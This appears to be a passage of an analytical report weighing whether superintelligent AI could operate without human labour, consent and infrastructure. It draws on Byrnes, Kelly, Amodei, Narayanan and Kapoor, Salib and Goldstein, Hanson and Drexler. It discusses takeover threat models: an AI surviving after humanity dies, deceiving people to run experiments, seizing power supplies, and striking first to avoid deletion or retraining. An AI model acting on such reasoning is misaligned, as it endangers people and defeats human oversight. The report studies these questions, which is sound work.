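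The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the creatures stand for us. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that the limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data lies far beyond what Einstein or the story's imaginary physicists achieved. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more binary digit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

The story mostly supports the view that speed would be enough for independence. Its heroes do what a human civilisation could do with enough time, using no kind of thought that humans lack. Speed isn't their only advantage, though, since they are cleverer than we are on average, and Yudkowsky's last line describes them as both smarter and faster than the creatures. Numbers matter less than one might think, at least towards the end, when only nine people are awake.

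The speed is extreme, however. Fitting half a billion years into three days means thinking roughly 60 billion times faster than the creatures, or about 60,000 times the higher of Bostrom's two speeds. In the same three days, a mind at a million times human speed would get about 8,200 years, and a mind at 10,000 times would get 82. Even 82 years is most of the century that the story's humans spent on proteins, so the plan might still work at much lower speeds if it needs only thought and data already collected.

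Two parts of the plan don't come from speed. The first is outside help from the creature who mixes the vials, the laboratories and the postal service. The second is the self-copying machinery, which the case for better thinking also relies on. Yudkowsky shows how fast minds might find such machinery without being a new kind of mind, but not what they would do if it turned out to be impossible.

### Salvaged chips and crude robots

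Byrnes rejects the objection that an AI would doom itself by wiping out humanity. He believes human-level AIs could kill everyone and then work their way back to running the world "after very little prep work".

Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment in an exchange of comments with a sceptical reader. Suppose every human dies at once, leaving one AI, about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a chip connected to a solar panel. It controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can start another copy of itself, and whenever they build a robot out of scrap, the copies have another one to control. Many houses contain decent graphics chips, and data centres contain far more. The robots can be crude. Byrnes points to a $20,000 remote-controlled model, built by students, that has no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. If a robot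 breaks, another can repair it. He grants that the copies would need a long time before they could run a whole chip industry, but no humans would be left to rush them.

The sceptic first objected that the grid would fail within days and leave the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get round that with car batteries and some wiring. The sceptic had missed that the AI didn't depend on the grid, and he then agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

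This concession covers less than it seems to, because the scenario also relies on Byrnes's guess that a copy needs only one graphics card. A card draws a few hundred watts, about what one rooftop panel gives in full sun, so running a copy day and night would take several panels and some batteries, which is quite feasible. But the sceptic expected the first really useful AIs to need more computing than Byrnes expects. If each copy needed a thousand cards, it would also need thousands of panels, and a few hundred million salvaged cards would support only a few hundred thousand copies. Another critic, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects weaker versions of any new design to appear first, on very large clusters of computers, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. An AI that came that early would need too much hardware to run on one street's scrap.

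Chips also wear out. AI Impacts puts their lifetime at about five to seven years, while Byrnes cites reports of decades and adds that an AI would keep irreplaceable chips clean and cool. The difference matters because the copies have to make their first new chips before too many of the old ones fail, and six years is very little time to rebuild one of the most complicated industries on Earth with home-made robots.

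Byrnes thinks the industry could be much simpler than ours. Human firms chose their methods to keep costs down, and they print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires extraordinarily complex machines. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns with machines that are far easier to build. These machines are too slow for any firm to use in mass production, but an AI could fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of them. This is a good argument that the supply chain need not be as complex as today's, but somebody would still have to build the millions of machines and supply them with power and pure materials.

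The robots are another weak point. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* doubts that today's humanoid robots come close to matching human hands, because even picking something up without crushing it takes very precise force. Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would learn to control robots the way people do, since people can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research programme. He also believes competent engineers can already make impressive mechanical hands from ordinary parts. He may be right, but hands that work well in a demonstration would still have to last through years of repair work.

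The two also argued about Stalin, whom Byrnes offered as proof that a merely human mind can come to rule a country. The sceptic answered that Stalin waited for years, already held a powerful post and took over a state that other people had built. He never had to create an economy from almost nothing. The example supports Karnofsky's claim that ordinary abilities can be enough to rule people, but it neither supports nor weakens Byrnes's claim about living without them.

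The salvage argument is the best reason to think that human-level minds could stop depending on human labour. It makes it plausible that they could do so eventually, if they inherited a large stock of human goods and had no enemies. Enemies would make this much less plausible, because any surviving people could easily stop two clumsy robots carrying solar panels down a street.

### Long chains and many places

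Speed and numbers help with different jobs. Suppose a plan has a thousand steps, each of which takes a person a day and depends on the result of the one before. One person needs 1,000 days, and a million people need almost as long because they can't work on the steps in parallel. A mind a hundred times faster finishes in ten days. Speed also gives a mind more time to react. If a security team takes ten minutes to notice an intruder, a mind that fast has had the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to decide what to do next.

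Many copies of a mind can work in many places at once. If a thousand power stations all need inspecting today, a thousand human-speed copies with robots on site can do it. A single very fast mind controlling the same robots would finish no sooner, because the walking and unscrewing would take just as long. For the same reason, Byrnes's salvagers would benefit more from another pair of arms than from faster thought, at least until they had to design a chip factory.

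Errors also accumulate over long chains of tasks. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports a finding by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete. METR found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. An AI that succeeded half the time at each such task would get through ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Thinking faster doesn't improve those odds, except by allowing more attempts, but extra copies can improve them by checking each step before the next one begins.

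### Rewriting Bun

A software project in May 2026 combined speed, numbers and checking. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of more than half a million lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to another language, Rust, to get rid of a class of memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how up to 64 copies of Claude rewrote it in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

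At the peak, the copies together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or 20 per copy even counting those that only reviewed the others' work, so speed and numbers both contributed. They could translate the 1,448 files in parallel, and within three days they had a full draft, which didn't work yet, and a list of about 16,000 errors. The other eight days went into stages that had to be done in order, because the program had to compile before it could start, and start before the copies could run the tests. The copies divided the work within each stage, but more copies wouldn't have let them skip a stage.

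Sumner was the only engineer in charge. He chose the project and the method, and spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any code existed. For most of the 11 days he watched the output and rewrote the copies' instructions when something went wrong, for instance when they overwrote one another's work. At the end he checked that the tests were really running and merged the new code himself. The team later found 19 things that the rewrite had broken, and has since fixed them all.

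Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But the result is in real use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The project suited a collective unusually well. It came in separate files, the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks could detect the copies' mistakes. A group of copies restarting an abandoned chemical plant would have none of these advantages.

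At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each year of engineering it replaced. Three hundred million such years, enough to match Karnofsky's population, would cost $16.5 trillion. An AI that controlled its own hardware wouldn't pay list prices, and the cost may fall a great deal. But at present, a rival population of that size would need resources that only a large part of the world economy could supply.

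Anthropic's own development work shows a limit of another sort. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of the code has become the new bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that one can speed up only in part:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that still goes at the old pace

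If people still have to do a twentieth of the work at their own pace, the whole job can go at most 20 times faster, however many AI copies do the rest. Anthropic describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The human share of the work would have to fall to between a hundredth and a thousandth of what it was for that to happen.

That remaining share is partly labour, because reviewers catch mistakes, and partly consent, because they decide what the company will use. In the Bun project, copies of Claude had already taken over most of the search for mistakes, while Sumner kept the decision to merge. That decision took almost no work, but the copies couldn't go ahead without it.

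## The view that the physical world holds back all three forms

Like human review, some physical processes don't speed up when thinking does. Cells take just as long to divide, and concrete to set, however many minds are waiting. People who hold this third view accept that machines may come to think better than humans, but they believe that thinking is seldom what delays a project. If they are right, a superintelligence of any form would take years to build its own means of production and would need people in the meantime.

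### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045. He says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly is replying to a story enthusiasts were telling, much like Yudkowsky's usual example. The AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold in a few more hours, and has the parts of its first tiny factory delivered by courier two days later. Kelly objects that the enthusiasts confuse intelligence with work. He calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism".

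He argues that nobody could find out why cells age by reading all the published biology, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Someone has to do the missing experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a short restatement, lists data, experience and creativity as things besides intelligence that solve problems. Creativity seems out of place on that list, since a quality superintelligence would presumably have plenty of it, but data and experience have to come from outside the mind.

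Kelly noticed that one essay on the other side claimed that even humans could probably solve the remaining problems if they had hundreds of years to think. This is the basic case for speed superintelligence, since a fast mind would have the equivalent of those centuries. History gives some support to both sides. Philosophers argued for over two thousand years about whether matter consists of atoms, and experiments settled the question in about a hundred. But Einstein worked out general relativity mostly from facts that physicists already had. It's hard to tell beforehand whether self-copying machinery would require new experiments or could be worked out mostly from what is already known.

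AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has largely achieved one step of the enthusiasts' story. It predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize, more than twenty years before Kelly's date. But it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and the tiny factory in the story has not been built.

Kelly accepts that a super AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would, so his advice to readers, "you can relax", goes further than his argument. If a machine needed ten years instead of ten days to replace its human suppliers, people would have time to respond, but they would still have to use that time.

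### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. They would have some of each of Bostrom's three advantages, although their quality would be only a little above the best humans'. Allowing for delays imposed by the physical world, Amodei guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

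He borrows an idea from economics to explain why the gain isn't larger. More intelligence does little for a project held up by a shortage of something else, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could be in short supply. The right-hand column below is an inference about an AI trying to operate without people.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Effect on an AI seeking independence |
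|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed | Slows its experiments and building work |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Matters wherever nobody has made the measurements |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Often avoidable, since an engineer can choose a predictable design |
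| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must follow legal rules | Matters only while people can enforce the rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Permanent, but seldom the first obstacle |

Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get round some of these limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals. He also rejects the view that better thinking would add very little. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to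 realise that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example counts against Kelly's view, because for much of that time biologists lacked an idea. It's less clear how long that was. Some of those years may have gone into developing other tools that made the idea easier to see, and discoveries always look more obvious in hindsight.

Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The second rate is at least as fast, but the two views are consistent if research has a fixed delay followed by a large yield. An orchard takes several years to produce its first apples whether a farmer plants ten trees or ten thousand, but the larger orchard then produces a thousand times as many. The delay matters more than the yield for independence, because an AI needs human suppliers until its first complete set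 of machinery works.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that Amodei assumes AIs will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for those five to ten years. Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote. He expects powerful AI to build still more powerful AI, but with less effect than one might imagine, because each gain in intelligence brings a smaller benefit than the last. That answer is plausible for biology but weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers and researchers don't have to wait for animals to age.

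### A project of 2,000 days

The last section used Amdahl's law to find the greatest possible speed-up of a project. The full formula also gives the speed-up for any particular gain in thinking speed. If thinking makes up a share p of a project, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project's time. Thinking ten times faster makes the project about 5.3 times faster, thinking a thousand times faster makes it 9.9 times faster, and thinking a million times faster still leaves it just short of 10. The tenfold gain therefore brings over half the possible speedup, and the difference between Bostrom's two speeds, 10,000 and a million times human speed, hardly matters. A project could finish a thousand times sooner only if less than a thousandth of its time went to anything other than thinking.

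The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for a mind that is only faster, but a larger group can do some of that work in parallel, and a better thinker may need to do less of it.

An invented example separates these effects. A project needs 1,000 days of thought and 100 experiments of ten days each. One team, doing the experiments in sequence, takes 2,000 days. In the table, a fast mind thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and a better thinker needs only 10 of the experiments.

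| Who does the project | Days of experiments | Days of thought | Total days | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human team | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| One fast mind | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Ten teams at human speed | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Ten fast teams | 100 | 0.1 | About 100 | 10 |
| A better thinker at human speed | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 |
| A better thinker who is also fast | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

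Speed alone only halves the time. While each experiment runs, the fast mind has about 27 subjective years to think about the next one. If it could use those years to choose experiments much better, it would begin to do what the better thinker does. Much of the disagreement between Kelly and Yudkowsky is about how much the extra thinking could improve those choices. Kelly argues that thinking can't produce the missing data.

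The ten teams do far better than the single fast mind, but only because the work can be split into independent parts. If each experiment depended on the result of the one before, nine of the ten laboratories would always be idle. The teams also need ten times as many benches and, at present, ten times as many technicians to do the physical work.

The better thinker at human speed does surprisingly badly, since it still has to do its 1,000 days of thought. If it is also fast, it finishes at about the same time as the ten fast teams, but with a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the laboratories. This would greatly help an AI that had to hire or deceive people to run its experiments, because it would need help from fewer people and fewer could notice.

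An AI with all three advantages could run its ten experiments at the same time in ten laboratories and finish in about ten days, provided the experiments didn't depend on one another. It would have to change the experiment to finish sooner.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on the limits that society sets. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes intelligence, which they regard as poorly defined, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They say we should look at power to judge AI's effects. They credit human power to tools more than to biology, much as Stewart-Williams credits culture, and they count AI among those tools.

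AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a rebuttal from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly. It answers the complaint about definitions with a joke from an earlier paper, which argues that no machine could be larger than a person because it's unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger or smaller than one. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, despite the unclear case of the snake. The comparison refutes the idea that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't address the point about power, since a superintelligent machine could still depend on physical infrastructure, as a jumbo jet depends on a runway to take off.

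The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. AlphaZero mastered board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better software, but it took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow pace to safety concerns, which limited how much more driving developers could risk at each round. AI Futures replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, the cars needed so many miles because their software learned inefficiently, and future AIs may learn from far less data.

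The reply is right that learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades of practice. But a teenager starts with about sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving, and we tolerate accidents by new drivers. Developers also have to show that their cars are safe, however quickly the cars learned. If human drivers have one serious crash in a million miles, a developer has to drive several million miles to show that its cars do better. An AI that answered to nobody could skip this proof, although it would suffer the losses when its own machines failed.

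Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new knowledge of medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and that societies probably won't allow AIs to increase such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they extended the argument to self-improvement. They say an AI can't, by improving its own design, remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. As an example of how slowly institutions can change, they cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

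AI Futures doubts that cautious institutions will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official prediction software, but doctors began asking ChatGPT themselves, and the rebuttal cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. AI companies are even quicker to use their own systems. AI Futures expects that a company with a superintelligence could use it to persuade officials to cut red tape.

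Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power are external "and should be", so their view is partly a recommendation and could fail if people don't follow it. Kelly's limits don't have this weakness, because persuading officials to waive a rule doesn't make cells divide sooner. In this report's terms, Kelly mostly describes a need for labour and time, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe a need for consent.

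### Where AI has moved fastest

If laboratory and building work hold research back, AI should progress fastest where it needs neither. So far, this seems true. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues list this batch among the achievements of the most advanced AI systems, along with a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster ways to multiply matrices, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs.

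A computer can check most of that work. In the list's one medical entry, AI systems hold tournaments to rank hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. They can do this quickly, but somebody still has to test the winners on cells and patients.

Another explanation for the pattern is that today's systems may be better at thinking about mathematics than about biology, because developers can train an AI on millions of problems when a computer can mark the answers. If so, some of the gap will close as the systems improve at biology, even if laboratories get no faster. The evidence doesn't separate the two explanations very well, since the lack of a quick test slows both the training and the research.

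Credit for a discovery in biology can also be hard to divide. Suppose a group of biologists studied an enzyme for four years and shared its findings with an AI, which then worked out what the enzyme does. The AI would have helped to make the discovery, but the case would be little evidence of how quickly it could have done so from the beginning, because the biologists had already done the laboratory work.

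Laboratories that run themselves would remove some of the delay. A robot can work through the night, and an AI that reads the results at once can start the next experiment a minute later. How much this helps depends on how much of an experiment's time is spent on handling and waiting for staff. If a ten-day experiment consists of eight days of cell growth and two days of handling, even perfect robots would need eight days. But they could finish within a few hours if the ten days were an hour's chemical reaction and a long wait for a technician. So the gain should be greatest in chemistry and materials research, and smallest in the work on ageing that Kelly chose as his example.

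Automation and speed are also separate from independence. Even a laboratory without technicians needs chemicals, spare parts and somebody to repair the robots.

### What no mind could infer or compute

An AI would face some limits even with unlimited laboratories. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds that apply to any superintelligence: fundamental physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, the complexity of computing problems, and logic.

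The limits from physics are mostly very generous. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt computer could in principle erase more than 10²⁰ bits a second. No computer comes close to this, and an AI would meet many other obstacles first.

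The limits from logic have just as little bearing on whether a superintelligence could act without humans. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running, but human engineers face the same limit and still write software that works.

The complexity of computational problems matters more in practice. A plan that consists of n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ versions, so each extra choice doubles the number. A computer a million times faster could check every version of a plan with only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Greater speed or numbers therefore help very little with such a search, but a better method may help a great deal. Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits often describe only the worst case, and that a good approximate answer may need far less computing.

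Ignorance limits even a perfect reasoner. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error grew tenfold every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only three days. Once a forecaster had extracted all the useful information from the old measurements, thinking harder about them wouldn't extend the forecast at all.

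Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of elections and other political events are already near such a limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple tools. AI Futures accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved a good deal since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it in the 1980s, so a ceiling proposed then would probably have been too low. AI Futures concedes that forecasting may be closer to its ceiling than, say, energy generation is. A superintelligence that depended on hundreds of people behaving as expected would have good reason to use machines instead.

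Only two of the six limits, real time and the manipulation of matter, closely resemble Kelly's complaint. Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run in real time, and building things takes time, energy and materials. But Genewein and colleagues warn that it isn't easy to judge from their list whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. Running a power station also doesn't require a machine to be all-powerful.

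### Ways round the waiting

People who expect faster change can accept all of this and reply that an AI would do fewer experiments, or quicker ones.

Simulation is the most obvious way to do fewer physical experiments. Kelly answers that people will have to test each simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. This is true, but engineers can test a model on a few dozen cases and then use it for thousands. Simulation works best for things that people design from parts they understand, and worst for organisms, economies and the weather. A factory is mostly made of such parts, although dust, wear and tacit knowledge are hard to model.

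Choosing experiments better could save even more. Suppose one of a million possible explanations is correct. A researcher who tested them one at a time would need about half a million tests on average. But if each test could rule out half of the remaining explanations, 20 tests would be enough. They could even run at the same time if the researcher numbered the explanations in binary and each test found a different digit of the correct explanation's number.

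In real research, scientists don't usually have a complete list of explanations, and few experiments rule out half of one. Sometimes a result rules out every explanation on the list, and the researcher has to think again before designing the next test. The calculation makes it plausible that a better thinker could manage with a tenth of the usual experiments. It doesn't establish whether the true figure is a tenth, a half or a thousandth, and the length of the wait depends heavily on that figure.

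A better idea can also make the tests smaller. Amodei observes that drug trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect a benefit. By the usual statistical rule, an effect twice as large needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two.

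The remaining way is to make each experiment quicker. In the invented project, if each experiment took one day instead of ten, the fast mind would finish in 101 days, as soon as the mind that was both better and fast. Small instruments can sometimes speed up experiments this much. The time a substance takes to spread through still liquid grows with the square of the distance, so it crosses a channel a tenth as wide in a hundredth of the time. Researchers can also use organisms that grow faster. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day, but findings in bacteria may not hold for people.

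The slowest examples on this side of the argument also have little to do with independence. Kelly writes about ageing, and Amodei mostly about medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years. To live without humans, an AI would need energy, materials, chips and repairs rather than cures for human diseases. Many experiments on energy, materials, chips and repairs take hours or weeks, and the AI could also ignore the rules that protect patients. But it would still have to construct buildings and test whether its machines last, and no instrument can show after a week how a bearing will look after five years of ordinary use. Engineers can run the bearing hotter and harder to wear it out sooner, but then they have to assume that it fails in the same way as it would in ordinary use.

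Existing workshops would have to make the first faster instruments and automated laboratories at their current pace. For now, people own those workshops and do much of the work in them.

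## The view that superintelligence would go on trading with people

People who hold this view expect an AI that needs people's workshops to pay to use them rather than take them, and to keep trading with people even after it could build its own. Some think human work would still be worth buying. Others think trade would be safer than fighting, or that AIs would need laws to deal with one another and the same laws would cover people.

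### Comparative advantage

The economic argument starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from exchange even if one is better at everything, because they give up different amounts of one good to produce another. Suppose an AI with a fixed stock of chips can produce 100 engineering designs a day or, by steering robots, 20 repairs. A person can produce one design or four repairs. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five designs for each repair, while the person gives up only a quarter of a design.

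Now suppose the AI needs four repairs a day and offers two designs for each.

| | The AI ends the day with | The person ends the day with |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 80 designs and its 4 repairs | 1 design |
| With trade | 92 designs and its 4 repairs | 8 designs |

Both are better off, and they would be at any price between a quarter of a design and five designs per repair.

The AI could become ten times better at both jobs without changing this, because a repair would still take it as long as five designs. If its robots improved but its designing did not, so that it could do 2,000 repairs a day, it would stop buying repairs, but the person could sell it designs instead. Comparative advantage disappears only when both would give up exactly the same number of designs to do one repair. But the person's work might be worth very little to the AI. Her day's work saves it a fifth of a day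 in the original example, and only a hundredth of a day with the better robots.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask when an AI would face opportunity costs like these. They imagine an AI that does every job better than people and wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has something better to do than look after its servers. It can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, the AI should hire people for the maintenance, since people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs, so it does better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

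Over the long run, the energy case looks more likely. A human body runs on about 100 watts, less than one graphics card. But crops turn at best around one per cent of sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity. So the land that feeds one person could supply roughly 2,000 watts, enough for several cards. The amount of sunlight reaching the Earth is also fixed, while factories can make more chips.

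### A game of attack and trade

Even when two sides can gain from trade, one may gain more by attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to examine this possibility, with humans and AIs as the two players. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. Such an AI therefore has a reason to strike first. In their model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. The payoff numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters.

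| What one side gets | If the other side attacks | If the other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| It doesn't | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve the problem. With these numbers, humans could make a protected AI work for them, keep 3,500 and leave it 1,500, and both sides would prefer that to war. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to stay peaceful and the humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone, which adds up to more than the 3,999 available. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that cost them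 money.

A treaty not to attack fails as well, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI could then sell a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the sale. In the model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 it could win by attacking, but the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than 5,000.

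The calculation leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. If the gains stay constant, that holds only for very patient players. If each exchange gains 3 and has a chance p of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ p, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is below about 1 in 1,667. An AI that expected to want only a thousand more things from people would get 3,000 from buying them. The condition would be easier to meet if the gains grew and harder to meet if robots improved.

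Contract rights don't remove the danger of war from the model either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside mutual trade. But the rights make peace a sensible choice for two sides that trust each other, whereas without them, peace is a mistake for either side. That is a considerable improvement if people and AIs can come to trust each other.

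Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade reduces conflict, but the groups involved couldn't easily have replaced each other's work with machines.

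Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of moderate power. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and fear nothing from them, and that law would then hardly matter. They don't think this applies to every superintelligence, because comparative advantage might keep people useful to some of them. But they would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, because an AI population could soon outnumber people many times over. If the copies were that numerous and coordinated easily, as in a collective superintelligence, contracts might no longer give them a reason for peace.

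### Property and law among many minds

Robin Hanson expects many AIs with different owners and aims, so he worries less about a single contest between AIs and humans. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he complained that futurists keep dreaming of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, in the form of space colonies, desktop factories and AIs that make everything for themselves. A living cell makes most of what it needs, as did a small tribe, but modern firms and countries grew rich by buying from all over the world.

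This is a good reason to expect a lot of trade in an advanced machine economy, but a weaker reason to expect people to take part, because the machines could divide their work among millions of specialists that are also machines.

Hanson's case for people therefore relies on property more than on jobs. *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares a world of far more capable robots to a country where one might retire. Retirees don't expect to sell many skills there and mostly care that the locals respect their property. Hanson thought people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they applied to us. An AI that helped confiscate people's shares would have reason to worry that its own might be taken next.

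However, people have often kept strict laws among themselves while robbing outsiders. Slave-owning societies, for example, enforced contracts between owners. AIs could easily tell a person from a machine, so a law that protected only machines would be simple to write. Hanson's argument is strongest where human and AI property is hard to separate. If pension funds and AIs held shares in the same companies, an attack on the companies would hurt both. The argument is weakest for a single dominant AI, or for a million copies with one shared goal, because neither would need courts to settle internal disputes.

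### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, whose calculations about tiny factories Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, doubts that there has to be a rival trader. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a large collection of AI services, in which one might design circuits, another might check the designs and another might translate. Together they could do whatever people wanted done, including developing new services, without forming a single mind with plans of its own.

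In Drexler's account, AI services can improve rapidly without a system that rewrites itself. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing a design, training it and testing the result. Services can take over these tasks one at a time, each time speeding up the development of the next service. People can still decide what to build, ask competing services for proposals and have other services look for faults. Each service does a bounded job with the resources it receives, and then stops.

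In this view, people trade with one another and use superintelligent systems as tools. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence all fit it, because a system can be fast, collective or brilliant without having lasting aims. The arrangement depends on consent, since every job begins with a person's request.

Drexler accepts that people could also build AIs that pursue long-term goals, but argues that they don't have to. They may do so anyway, because customers like to assign a long job and return when it's done, and companies already sell AIs that work by themselves for hours. People might also hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing it. So Drexler makes a good case that superintelligence could stay inside human institutions, but a weaker one that it would actually stay there.

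### Sunlight, wages and ants

In a 2024 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky replies to people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached us would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is $77, based on Yudkowsky's figure of $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't give it to someone just because they ask.

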